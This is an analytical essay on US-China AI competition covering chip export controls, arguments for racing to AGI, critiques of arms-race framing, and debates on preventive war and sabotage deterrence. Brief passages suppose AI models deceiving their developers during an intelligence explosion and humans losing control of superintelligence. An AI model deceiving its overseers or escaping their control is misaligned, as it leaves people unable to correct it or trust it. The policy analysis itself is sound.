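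The commissioners were less clear about what winning would mean. They wrote in the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report* that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon", so they did not have a single finish line in mind. They came closest to the decisive-advantage framing in their conclusion, which says that advances in AI "build on themselves" and bring significant advantages to whoever moves first. This kind of momentum, which a company with a popular app also has, does not imply the power to conquer rival countries. In *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of the same report, the commissioners expected world leadership to go to the nation with the most resilient and productive economy.

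They also considered stability, which later advocates of racing often did not. They wanted the United States to state publicly that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. They asked for talks with competitors on how AI affects crises, and for a regular high-level dialogue with Beijing on technology. They opposed a general break in trade and research, proposing "targeted disentanglement" in a few sectors instead.

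The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* read the commission's report as a call to arms that reflected a view, widely held among senior policymakers of both parties, that America was in a protracted struggle with China for global supremacy. That reading is one-sided but has some basis, since the commissioners wanted the armed forces ready for AI by 2025 and non-military research spending doubled every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Congress voted $52 billion for the chip industry in 2022, but the American and Chinese governments did not hold their first formal talks on AI until May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

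### A lead without a limit

The most important change in official language concerned chips. In a September 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). The Commission had recommended a similar lead eighteen months earlier, of at least two generations in microelectronics. Sullivan said such a lead was no longer enough, and that the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the most advanced processors and memory.

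Suppose a new generation of chips arrives every two years and doubles performance. If Washington always lets China buy chips that are two generations old, China stays four years behind, the American advantage stays at a factor of 4, and the chips China can buy improve as fast as American ones. If Washington instead freezes the limit at today's level, over ten years the gap grows from two generations to seven, and the advantage from a factor of 4 to a factor of 128, unless China learns to make better chips itself.

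In Fearon's account, fear of decline drives preventive war. A steady gap gives a rival no reason for that fear, but a gap designed to widen might. How much this matters depends on how far chips decide military strength and how quickly China can build its own, both open questions in 2022. Even so, the stated aim of "as large of a lead as possible" is much more alarming to a rival than an aim of staying "two generations" ahead.

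Sullivan did not mention AGI. He called computing, biotechnology and clean energy "force multipliers" and talked about factories, visas and allies as much as about China. But his remarks on export controls would have stood out in Beijing. He said restrictions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine had forced it to put dishwasher chips in military equipment. This proved, he said, that export controls could go beyond prevention to impose costs on adversaries and "even over time degrade their battlefield capabilities".

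Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted chip sales to China. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, gave military and humanitarian reasons in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). It said China used advanced chips and supercomputers to produce weapons of mass destruction and other advanced military systems, speed up military decisions and planning, improve autonomous weapons, and commit human rights abuses. Alan Estevez, who headed the bureau, said he wanted to keep sensitive technology from China's military, intelligence and security services.

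The rules covered the most capable AI chips, anything bound for a Chinese supercomputer, and the machines for making advanced chips. They also stopped Americans from helping certain Chinese factories without a license. The limits for factories were fixed numbers:

- logic chips with three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below
- DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or less
- flash memory with 128 layers or more

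The Bureau of Industry and Security would by default refuse licenses for Chinese-owned factories above these limits and would consider foreign-owned ones case by case. The default applied whoever the factory's customers were, so it also covered plants making phone processors. This is broader than one would expect from a rule aimed only at the armed forces, though outsiders cannot easily tell where a chip will end up.

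According to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), the bureau said at a public briefing on 13 October that the controls reflected the new approach of keeping as large a lead as possible, and cited Sullivan's speech. Within one week, Washington had thus justified the controls both by what the Chinese military did with chips and by how far ahead America should be. A Chinese official could accept the first reason as ordinary caution and still see the second as a plan to hold China back.

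Neither explanation included a point at which the United States would have won. After leaving office, Sullivan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington needed "a clear definition of success" to prevail in the technology rivalry.

### How AGI joined the policy

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, almost eight weeks after the chip controls, so public excitement about chatbots can't explain the controls. Some of the people involved, though, had been following AI research. Ben Buchanan, who later became the White House's special adviser on AI, had argued in *The AI Triad* (2020) that machine learning depends on algorithms, data and computing power, and that computing power is the easiest of these for a government to control.

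ChatGPT and its successor models made that argument much more consequential. Researchers had found that language models improve fairly predictably when developers train them with more computing power. Anyone who extended the trend could conclude that enough chips would produce AGI, perhaps within a few years, and in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all talking about such systems. By that reasoning, limiting China's access to chips would also delay its progress to AGI, and the existing controls could do this without being redesigned. In October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened them, after Nvidia had made chips for China that fell just under the first limits. The same month Biden ordered American developers to report any training run that used more than 10²⁶ computational operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time.

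By October 2024 a presidential memorandum reflected the belief that the most capable models mattered most. Brainard (2024) wrote in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum* that keeping the American lead in the most advanced models "will be vital for our national security in coming years". Buchanan went further after leaving government, telling the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that he expected extraordinarily capable systems within a few years, probably during Trump's second term, and that leading in them was fundamental to American security. An interview given afterwards is weaker evidence than a record made at the time, but this one suggests that expectations of AGI influenced policy more than the published documents show.

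The last of the Biden documents combines both framings. In January 2025, a week before Trump took office, the administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have set limits on advanced chip exports to most of the world. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the goal was that "the world's AI runs on American rails". That language fits the market-share framing. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries, which is closer to the decisive-advantage framing.

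The rule tried to do both by treating buyers differently:

| Buyer | What the rule allowed |
|---|---|
| Anyone in 18 close allies and partners | No limit |
| Small orders elsewhere, such as those of universities and hospitals | Up to roughly 1,700 advanced chips with no license |
| Approved companies based in the United States or a close ally | Data centres worldwide, with at most 7% of the company's chips in any one country outside the allied group |
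| Approved companies based in other countries not "of concern" | Up to 320,000 chips over two years |
| All other buyers in a country outside the allied group | 50,000 chips between them, or 100,000 if their government signed an agreement with Washington |
| China and other arms-embargoed countries | Presumption of refusal |

An approved American company with a million controlled chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States and at least 750,000 in the United States and allied countries. It could have put no more than 70,000 in a country such as India, which is plenty for serving Indian customers but a tight limit for training a leading model there. The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for the most advanced closed models, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

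Neither winning customers nor reaching a capability first seems to explain the chip export rule on its own. The Biden administration capped sales to India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, which fell outside the group of 18, but it still allowed the export of many chips that it could have kept at home. The formal justification, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), did not depend on AGI. It cited the risks of amateurs building chemical or biological weapons, powerful cyberattacks, mass surveillance and military uses, and relied on assessments by the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security. The Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

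The official record up to January 2025 shows a government that wanted to be far ahead and increasingly believed that the best models had special importance. The record doesn't show it publicly claiming that the leader would dominate the world, a claim that came mainly from outside the executive branch.

### The case for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument that AI is a race for a decisive lead in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024. He had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems more capable than people, until the company fired him that April. People well outside the AI industry read the essay, including Ivanka Trump, who recommended it on social media.

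He starts by estimating that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms were adding a similar gain. Together, these amount to about a tenfold increase each year, and up to a 100,000-fold increase between GPT-4 and the end of 2027. A jump of about that size separated GPT-2, which he compares to a preschool child, from GPT-4, which he compares to a clever high-school student. He thinks another jump of that size could plausibly produce AI able to do the work of an AI researcher.

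In the next step, the intelligence explosion, laboratories could run millions of copies of such a researcher, which might do a decade's work on algorithms in a year or less. The *Summary of Situational Awareness* puts the arrival of vastly superhuman systems about a year after AGI. These systems would then speed up every other science, including weapons research.

Aschenbrenner's military example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had one of the largest armies in the world, yet lost thousands of tanks while the American-led coalition lost a few dozen, because the coalition's sensors, aircraft and precision weapons were a generation or so ahead. If superintelligence compressed decades of military research into a few years, a lead of a year or two might bring a similar advantage. He thinks this advantage could extend even to nuclear deterrence. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers,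 swarms of tiny drones might disable them, and better defences might stop whatever was left.

He also thought China could catch up. It was making fairly advanced chips despite the controls, it was building power stations faster than America, and it could steal algorithms and model weights from laboratories with poor security. He concludes in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI. A dictator with superintelligence would have loyal machines in place of soldiers and police who might refuse orders, and could perhaps stay in power permanently.

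Much of this is about fear of losing, but he also argues that a large lead makes everyone safer. Aalborg University, which assigns the essay as course reading, lists "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety" among the key sections. Suppose an American laboratory discovers, halfway through the intelligence explosion, that its models are deceiving it. It can't stop to fix the problem without risking defeat if China is two months behind, but with a two-year lead it can spend six months on the problem and still be well ahead. On this argument, a close race is dangerous, and a government that worries about careless development should want a wide lead.

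He doubts that the two countries could agree to stop short of superintelligence. Arms control treaties are stable when cheating gains a country little, but either country could break this one and gain a decisive military lead within months, before the other had time to respond. He would therefore wait until the United States was clearly going to win, and then offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of the technology. China would accept limits on dangerous uses because it knew it could no longer win.

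Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about medicine and economic growth. He thought that "powerful AI", which he described as a country of geniuses in a data centre, could arrive as early as 2026. He believed that nothing about the technology guaranteed it would favour democracy, so democracies had to make sure that it did. He called the strategy an "entente" and credited the idea to work at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute.

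In Amodei's entente, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and slow its adversaries by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI, from cures to economic growth, to any country that supported it, much as Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme offered civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they would do better to take the same offer than to fight a stronger opponent. Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Cold War ended and democracy seemed to be spreading.

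A month later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose 12 members are appointed by party leaders in Congress, endorsed the race to AGI. The first recommendation in its 2024 annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the proposal, the government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give the project the highest priority rating for supplies. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, and that countries that first exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

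The case for a government programme is stronger than its critics usually allow. If AGI brings even a fraction of the military power that Aschenbrenner expects, it makes little sense to leave its development to private firms with ordinary security, ordinary electricity contracts and shareholders to satisfy. A state programme could protect the model weights, get power stations built, and answer to elected officials. If China reached AGI first in 2030, the American government would have to account for how it had responded to a warning in 2024.

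These proposals rest on the belief that an American or democratic lead would be stabilising, and the case for it is coherent. A rival that is far behind has little hope of winning, so it has less reason to take risks. The leader has time to be careful. Democracies answer to voters and courts, which makes them less likely to use their strength for conquest. Supporters can point to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs and did not use them to subdue the Soviet Union. A rival also loses less by conceding if cooperation would bring it cures and growth.

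The weak point is the transition from the present balance to the wide lead. If China trails by six months and expects to trail by a decade, it still has good options that it may well lose once the gap is that wide, and they get worse with every month it waits. The proposed deal doesn't remove this problem, because China would have to believe a promise of non-interference from a country that could soon break it without consequences. Fearon found the same difficulty in bargains between a rising and a declining state. Aschenbrenner partly concedes the point, since one of his reasons for offering a deal is to avoid a last desperate attempt at sabotage. But he would make the offer when China had the most to fear, after American victory had become clear.

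Amodei's comparison with 1991 has a related flaw. Moscow accepted the loss of its empire while it still had thousands of nuclear weapons that nobody could destroy in a first strike. The West was richer and had better aircraft, but it never threatened to take away Moscow's ability to retaliate. The kind of lead Aschenbrenner describes would threaten that ability, so the peaceful end of the Cold War isn't much of a guide to how a nuclear power would respond to such a lead.

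The physicist Max Tegmark objected on different grounds. *The AGI Entente Delusion* called the entente "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests" and said that some supporters privately called the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". Tegmark argued that nobody knows how to control AGI, so a democracy that won the race would lose control of the result just as a dictatorship would. He wanted countries to agree on safety standards and develop AI tools that stay under human control. A wide lead helps only if it gives the winner enough time to solve the control problem, and Tegmark and Aschenbrenner disagree about whether a year or two would be enough.

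The commissioners also gave too little support for their claim that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely examined their report soon after it appeared and found very little evidence for the claim. The Manhattan Project is itself an awkward precedent. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl pointed out in a 2022 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that American scientists hurried to build the bomb because they feared a German one, although Germany had given up a large-scale effort in 1942. American politicians made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when they warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The Soviet Union turned out to have only a handful of intercontinental missiles, and the United States was ahead.

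In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's forecasts against later events and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner had expected a security response, but commercial deals and looser export controls followed instead. The technical trend on which the decisive-advantage framing rests held up fairly well, but the government did not act as if it believed the consequences would follow.

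### Early warnings about the word "race"

Researchers were objecting to this language years before most people outside the field had heard of AGI. In their 2018 paper on a race for strategic advantage, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race could by itself spread insecurity, displace open discussion of what AI should be for, and bring about the race it described. They warned that countries in a race would skimp on safety, that the contest might turn into open or covert conflict, and that victory would give a great deal of power to whichever group came first. They suggested that politicians describe AI as a shared project and that AI researchers speak up as atomic scientists had done.

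Three American analysts made related arguments in the spring of 2019. Justin Sherman, writing for the think tank New America, thought that "arms race" was misleading because AI is many technologies and because American and Chinese companies and researchers depended on each other. He expected the phrase to cause bad policy, because officials who believed in a single winner would cut useful ties and pay too little attention to how authoritarian governments were using AI on their own citizens.

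Heather Roff argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that AI is a set of techniques with mostly civilian uses, not a weapon, and that countries competing in AI research are not in an arms race. If they call it one, she warned, they may increase their rivalry and make a real conflict more likely.

Paul Scharre wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the main danger was that the perception of a race would lead every country to deploy unsafe systems before testing them properly, rather than that a country would fall behind. In a 2021 article he added that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race in the usual sense, but that the pressure to hurry was real. That pressure, he wrote, might for example lead a military to hand decisions to machines because its opponent's machines were faster, until events moved too quickly for people to control.

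These critics of the arms race metaphor are often grouped together, but they predicted different harms. Roff, like Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, thought the language could make conflict more likely. Sherman worried mostly about bad decisions on trade, research and rights, and Scharre about accidents. Only the prediction about conflict bears directly on strategic stability, though an accident between two armed forces in a crisis would also affect it. The other harms could occur while the two countries remained at peace, and could also occur under the market-share framing.

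None of these authors had much evidence that words had changed what governments did. They reasoned from history and from the logic of competition. They may also have overestimated how far the metaphor had spread. *Mainframes* (2020), by Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI from a seven-year period. The number that described AI as a competition grew, but their share fell because other coverage of AI grew faster.

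### What experiments have found

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the experiment that comes closest to the question, as part of *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), a survey of 2,000 American adults that the polling company YouGov conducted in June 2018. They told participants that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The others read one of three short news items:

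- a national security official said that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of nuclear war
- a similar warning about war came with an appeal by Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of all people

Participants then gave their opinion of two policies. Under one, the United States would invest more in military AI to keep from falling behind, even if that made the arms race worse. Under the other, it would work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

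Zhang and Dafoe had written the statements as opposites, but people tended to agree with both, and their answers to the two were almost unrelated. Participants apparently saw no conflict between moving faster and agreeing to slow down. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that communicating the dangers of an arms race requires explaining the trade-off between the policies, not just warning people about the race. Most participants also did not think that either country's AI research was the best in the world, so the public did not yet see the two countries as far ahead of everyone else.

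Each of the experiment's four groups had at most about 500 people, so chance alone can produce a gap of around six percentage points between two groups. A more important limitation is that everyone, including the control group, read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore compares only messages about an arms race, and can't show whether people respond differently when they hear about a contest for customers or no contest at all.

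In a 2016 study, Michael Horowitz found that Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons depended on context, with support rising when people read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. This fits the idea that news of a rival's progress creates support for an arms build-up. But the finding concerns a weapon that a rival is actually building, and the news would have the same effect whatever anyone called the competition.

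Later experiments on AI and conflict have mostly varied factors other than how the rivalry is described. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024), for instance, put 214 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They varied how accurate an AI-enabled weapon was and how well its operators had trained with it, but kept the description of the rivalry the same.

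The experimental evidence is thin, and little of it concerns the people whose beliefs matter most. Researchers could test the framing's effect by giving officials or military officers the same facts about a rival's chips and models, describing the contest to some as a race for dominance and to others as a fight for market share, and asking what they would do in a crisis. They would need Chinese as well as American participants, because the argument about stability depends on how the rival reacts.

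## 2024 to 2026: would a race for decisive advantage lead to war?

Advocates of a race expected a wide American lead to keep the peace. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued from those advocates' own assumptions that trying to gain such a lead could start a war. Researchers have since debated whether one nuclear power would attack another to stop it from building an AI system.

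### How the case for racing turns on itself

The case for racing to superintelligence needs two assumptions, according to Katzke and Futerman. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments care most about survival and understand what superintelligence would mean for it. Without the first assumption there is nothing to win, and without the second the rival wouldn't be racing. Katzke and Futerman grant both and then look at an American project from Beijing:

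1. A decisive advantage over a nuclear power has to include the ability to stop it from retaliating.
2. China understands this, so it regards the American project as a threat to its survival.
3. China could not resist once the project had succeeded, so it has to act earlier.
4. It can either steal the research and keep pace, or try to stop the project by force.

The security of American AI laboratories determines which of these China chooses. If security is poor, China copies the work, much as the Soviet Union learned key secrets of the Manhattan Project, and the United States loses its lead. If security is good, force is China's only remaining option. Aschenbrenner wanted laboratories to protect their models far better than they did in 2024. On this argument, following his advice would make theft harder and an attack more tempting.

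One objection is that a nuclear war would be at least as bad for China as American superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman reply that Chinese leaders might expect a limited attack to stay limited, because Washington would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange.

They consider three ways in which the United States could race without much risk of war. China might not have noticed how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have no reason to hurry. Washington might try to hide the project, but it would probably be too large. Or China might hold back because it thought it could win, but that would require a very close race, which would remove the safety margin that Aschenbrenner wanted.

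Katzke and Futerman also argue that the winner might lose control of its superintelligence, or that the few people who controlled it might end democracy at home. They see the race as a trust dilemma, like Jervis's stag hunt, because these dangers make winning less attractive. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state therefore does better by holding back if it sees more than a 1 in 9 chance that the other will too, so an agreement could survive fairly weak inspections.

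This result depends heavily on setting the value of winning alone at 2. An American official who expects to control superintelligence and use it well would set it much higher. At 9, the official should hold back only if China is more likely than not to do the same. Above 10, the official should race even if certain that China will hold back, and the trust dilemma has become a prisoner's dilemma. Hope for an agreement therefore depends on both governments believing that winning alone would be worth little more than a tie.

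Katzke and Futerman don't object to every kind of technological competition. They wrote in late 2024 that most American politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence. If AI spreads through economies gradually, as the machines of the Industrial Revolution did, other countries can probably keep up militarily and would gain little by attacking the leader.

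### Peace by threat of sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They agreed that a bid for dominance would invite attack, but thought the threat of attack could keep the peace. If each government expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt to monopolise superintelligence, none has much reason to try. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

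Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, divide the argument into four claims: superintelligence would bring world domination; China would rather risk war than live under American domination; the United States would rather give up some AI development than fight China; and both countries would therefore settle for slower development under agreed limits. Wildeford and Delaney could not tell whether the argument was a forecast or a recommendation. Someone who appears to be one of the paper's authors replied in a comment below their article that it is both, since large AI projects happen to be vulnerable at present and governments should keep them that way.

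Despite its name, this scheme is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a government threatens to retaliate if it is attacked, whereas here it threatens to attack a project that has not yet harmed anyone, based on a guess about what the project will become.

Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, published a critical reply the same month. Mazarr later restated their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*: the threat is hard to believe, intelligence about a rival's progress is too unreliable, and there is no clear threshold at which to act. He proposes mutual restraint and greater resilience instead. David Abecassis adds in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the scheme assumes states can detect dangerous progress and interrupt it before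 the AI system becomes much more capable.

### What a government would have to weigh

A government considering an attack has to weigh how much it would lose if its rival got ahead, how likely it thinks that is to happen soon, how likely an attack is to prevent it, and how much it might lose by attacking. Suppose it counts subordination as a loss of 100, thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival's project will lead to it, and gives an attack a 40% chance of stopping the project. Attacking then reduces its expected loss by 100 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 20. If the attack also carries a 10% chance of nuclear war, which the government counts as a loss of 300, attacking adds an expected loss of 30, so the government waits.

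| Situation | Loss if the rival wins | Confidence that it will | Chance an attack works | Value of attacking | Choice at a cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous signs | 100 | 50% | 40% | 20 | Wait |
| Clear signs | 100 | 90% | 40% | 36 | Attack |
| Clear signs, well-protected project | 100 | 90% | 10% | 9 | Wait |
| Rival will win only customers | 5 | 90% | 40% | 1.8 | Wait |

The numbers are invented to show how the considerations interact. The government in the second row attacks even though it thinks nuclear war would be three times as bad as subordination, because it considers war unlikely and subordination nearly certain. The last row illustrates the market-share argument, since no government would run a 10% risk of nuclear war over lost sales.

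### How large the shift in power would be

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents sharply conflicting views on what would happen to nuclear deterrence. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the volume. In one chapter, James Fearon, whose work on bargaining explains preventive war, argues that AGI would not free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation.

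To escape that threat, a state would need to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work on the first attempt, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligent system could give a leader a reliable estimate of the chance of success. The rival could also deploy decoys and toss coins to decide where to move its launchers, and even a superintelligent system could not predict the tosses without their physical details.

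Perfect defence looks even harder to him. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country that can't get its missiles through has reason to look for another way to deliver its bombs. Russia has already done this with Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo it developed partly because it worried about American missile defences.

Fearon uses North Korea to show how little economic strength matters once both sides have nuclear weapons. North Korea has a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads than the United States, but the United States can neither invade it safely nor make it disarm. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict since then to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent, and few things would matter more to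 China's leaders than their own survival. If this is right, AGI could make the United States much richer without enabling it to conquer China, so a rational Chinese government would have much less reason to attack.

Fearon's argument is strongest when applied to weapons like the ones people can already imagine. It is weaker when applied to superintelligence as its advocates describe it, because he declines to guess what such a system could do. He allows that his reasoning would fail if an AI could control the minds of leaders or officers, but says that nuclear strategy would then hardly be the main problem. Rendall and colleagues quote the political theorists Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who liken such a system's powers to those of a god. They suggest that humans debating whether it could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas pondering how people might defeat them. That is a reason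 to doubt confident answers on either side. But a government can't wait for the debate to end, and Chinese planners may prepare for the worst even if Fearon is probably right.

Fearon's reassurance also applies only to countries that have taken care to protect their nuclear forces. He expects a country that feels its deterrent weakening to build more weapons and change how it operates them, which he considers costly and possibly dangerous. If AI took one year to greatly improve an opponent's ability to find launchers, and countermeasures took five, there would be four dangerous years before deterrence recovered.

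Wildeford and Delaney doubt for different reasons that the shift would be large. When they wrote in April 2025, China was only about six months behind the United States, and AI was advancing slowly enough for other countries to adjust. China could also probably steal a leading model if it wanted one. The commenter on their article replies that a short delay can hide a large difference in ability. If automated research made progress twelve times as fast as usual, a country six months behind would be missing what used to be six years of work. Much of the disagreement about the size of the shift therefore comes from disagreement about whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

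### Whether the rival would see it coming

Radar and satellites can detect missiles in flight, and everyone understands what the missiles mean. AI, by contrast, improves bit by bit, and each step looks too small to justify a war. Wildeford and Delaney ask at what point China would decide that the United States had gone too far. The comment on their article suggests drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human help. According to the comment, such an effort would probably take months, which would leave time to notice and disrupt it. But people are likely to hand research over to AI gradually. AI coding agents already play an important role in AI engineering, and Rendall and colleagues think this may be an early stage of the same process. A government that waits for full automation might therefore struggle to say when it began.

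Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, notes in his chapter that few companies make advanced chips and that large data centres are easy to spot, so governments can estimate how much computing power a rival has. But they can't tell from outside whether the rival is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and his co-authors admit.

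Delaney has since reviewed the debate in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. He expects China to follow American progress closely, because American companies are unlikely to have good enough security to prevent it. He also reports that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders could therefore receive accurate intelligence about an American project and still not see it as a threat.

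Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks uncertainty about AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and limits, and went through repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She fears a similar period in which everyone expects powerful AI and nobody knows who has it. If development went faster, and governments could follow it through published tests and estimates of computing power, their expectations would be more accurate. AGI might then help them simulate crises and see how an opponent would interpret a threat.

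Kreps's argument addresses only one of the two reasons for war that Fearon gave in 1995. Better information helps when states misjudge each other's strength or intentions. It doesn't help a state that correctly expects to become much weaker and can't trust its rival's promises. Faster development would also give that state less time to adjust. In the table, more information moves the government from waiting to attacking. Whether openness calms or alarms the government depends on how large a gap it reveals. Kreps also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves plenty of time to build the institutions her proposal needs.

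Brundage expected much less time. He predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. American and Soviet leaders took years to develop hotlines and a shared understanding of deterrence, but AI might change the strategic position in weeks or months. A government that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike first, even on incomplete evidence. Brundage wants common safety and security standards, with inspections to check that countries follow them.

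Secrecy has its own dangers. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. One government might also start a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had already broken into its military computers. A race would probably also speed up the automation of warfare. Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before any leader can intervene. Such a war could begin between countries that never believed a decisive advantage was possible, so changing how they describe the race would do little to prevent it.

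### Whether an attack could stop it

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states can already sabotage modern AI development. Wildeford and Delaney are less sure that sabotage would achieve much. A company can rebuild what it loses or move its work elsewhere, and a government that expects attacks can protect its most important facilities. Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics, adds in his chapter of the RAND and Perry World House volume that the American AI industry is already hard to cripple because it is so large and varied.

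An attacker may be content with a delay. If China is six months behind, an attack that sets American companies back a year puts China ahead. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr noticed that this makes retaliation in kind a poor deterrent, because the country that is behind might accept the destruction of both projects. The leading country would have to threaten something worse than an attack on the other side's data centres, which would be more dangerous to carry out.

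China may also have better options than attacking. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might let the Americans reach AGI first, copy the results, and put them to use faster. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. In either case an attack would be a mistake, because it would destroy research that China hoped to use. Katzke and Futerman themselves argue that China is less likely to use force if it can steal the technology. The half of their dilemma that leads to war would therefore require much better security than American companies had in 2025.

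*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. The idea comes from the Cold War, when both superpowers learned to protect their nuclear forces. Hendrycks and his co-authors want the opposite. They would keep AI projects vulnerable so that nobody can get far ahead of the others.

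The Cold War precedent is weaker support for resilience than it first appears. A missile submarine that survives an attack lets its owner retaliate, and both sides can have one, whereas an AI project that survives might give its owner the dominance that the attacker feared. Protecting the project makes an attack less likely to succeed, as in the third row of the table, but the rival can also see that its chance to act is disappearing. If a government plans to harden its data centres over three years, its rival has to decide within that time whether to attack. Mueller acknowledges a related conflict: "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure."

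### What a war would cost

The strongest reason to doubt that a race would lead to war is that both countries have nuclear weapons. Even if it used no missiles, an attacker could not be sure the conflict would stay small. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination, which may never come, to the risk of a nuclear war they had started themselves.

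Governments also currently treat training an AI model as normal business and attacking a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in AI Frontiers that norms change as officials understand what is at stake, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but if officials come to see sabotage as ordinary self-defence, an attacker can expect a milder response, and attacks on projects that pose no such danger become easier to justify.

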